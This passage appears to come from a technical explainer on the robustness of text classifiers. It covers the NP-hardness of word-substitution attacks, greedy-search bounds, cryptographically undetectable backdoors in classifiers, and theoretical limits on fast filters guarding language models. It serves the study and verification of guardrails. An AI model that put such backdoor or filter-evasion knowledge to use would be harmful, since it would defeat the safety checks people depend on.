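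*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proved a similar result for text. Finding the most damaging set of up to m word replacements is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem), even for some classifiers with a convex (bowl-shaped) scoring function. The proof starts from subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target.

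Suppose a text has five replaceable words, and replacing them adds 3, 5, 8, 14 and 21, respectively, to a total s that starts at zero. A classifier computes |s − 27|, which takes two ReLU functions, and passes the text only if the result is below 0.5. At least one version of the text passes exactly when some of the five numbers add up to 27, as 5, 8 and 14 do. With 60 replaceable words, there would be about 10^18 combinations, too many to check one by one.

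A program can solve the problem quickly when the numbers are small. If each of the 60 replacements adds a whole number no larger than 100, the total can't exceed 6,000, so in a fraction of a second the program can go through the words one at a time and record every possible total. The problem becomes hard only when the numbers are very large. NP-hardness describes the hardest cases, and the classifier in use may not be one of them.

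If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, then no fast and sound certificate can cover every robust text for every network, and no fast search can find every failure. Better methods can narrow the gap between the two bounds but can't close it for every classifier. The gap can still be small for a particular classifier, as it was for Jia and colleagues' convolutional network.

Lei and colleagues also identified a condition under which a greedy search, which makes the best available replacement at each step, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase in the wrong label's score. The condition is diminishing returns, meaning that a replacement never raises that score more after other replacements than it would have before them.

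Under this condition, even a failed search can prove robustness. Suppose the wrong label's score starts at 0.10, the label changes at 0.50, and a greedy search raises the score only to 0.30. The largest possible increase is at most 0.20/0.632, or 0.316, so no allowed set of replacements can raise the score above 0.416. Lei and colleagues proved that the condition holds for simplified convolutional networks and for recurrent networks that process words in sequence and store only a single number as memory. They did not prove it for transformers.

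### What queries cannot reveal

People who test a commercial classifier often can't see its weights, so they must judge it by its answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on such tests in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can produce a second version with a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the label of any input by altering the input slightly. Without the key, nobody with realistic computing power can query the two versions and find even one input on which they differ.

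A classifier and a copy with a secret backdoor would have practically the same validation accuracy and detection rate, and would hold up equally well against any feasible search by someone without the backdoor's key. Yet the original could be robust while the copy had a worst-case error close to 100%. Queries alone therefore can't establish a lower bound on the robust accuracy of an arbitrary classifier. For some training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who inspects the weights.

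A backdoor can't make a sound certificate false. If an allowed change to a text can trigger the backdoor and alter the text's label, the text can't receive a certificate. If each perturbation set is small enough for a tester to check every version, doing so will also reveal the backdoor.

Voting methods avoid the limit on queries because the proof for a smoothed classifier holds even if the original classifier behaves as badly as possible on altered copies. A hidden fault therefore can't overturn a certified vote within the stated radius. Erase-and-check has the same advantage for added words if its filter reliably flags the original request.

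In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a related limit on filters that guard language models. Under cryptographic assumptions, no filter much faster than the model it guards can catch every harmful prompt for every model.

Theorems of this kind prove that some classifier or model with the bad property exists, often by constructing one. They don't show that a particular guardrail contains a backdoor, that its robustness is hard to verify, or that the model behind it can exploit its limits. They also don't give a miss rate or the number of changes an adversary would need. A deployed filter could be much easier to verify than the worst case, or so fragile that a simple search defeats it. To find out, its developers have to choose a perturbation set, search for failures in the filter itself, and try to prove that it is robust.
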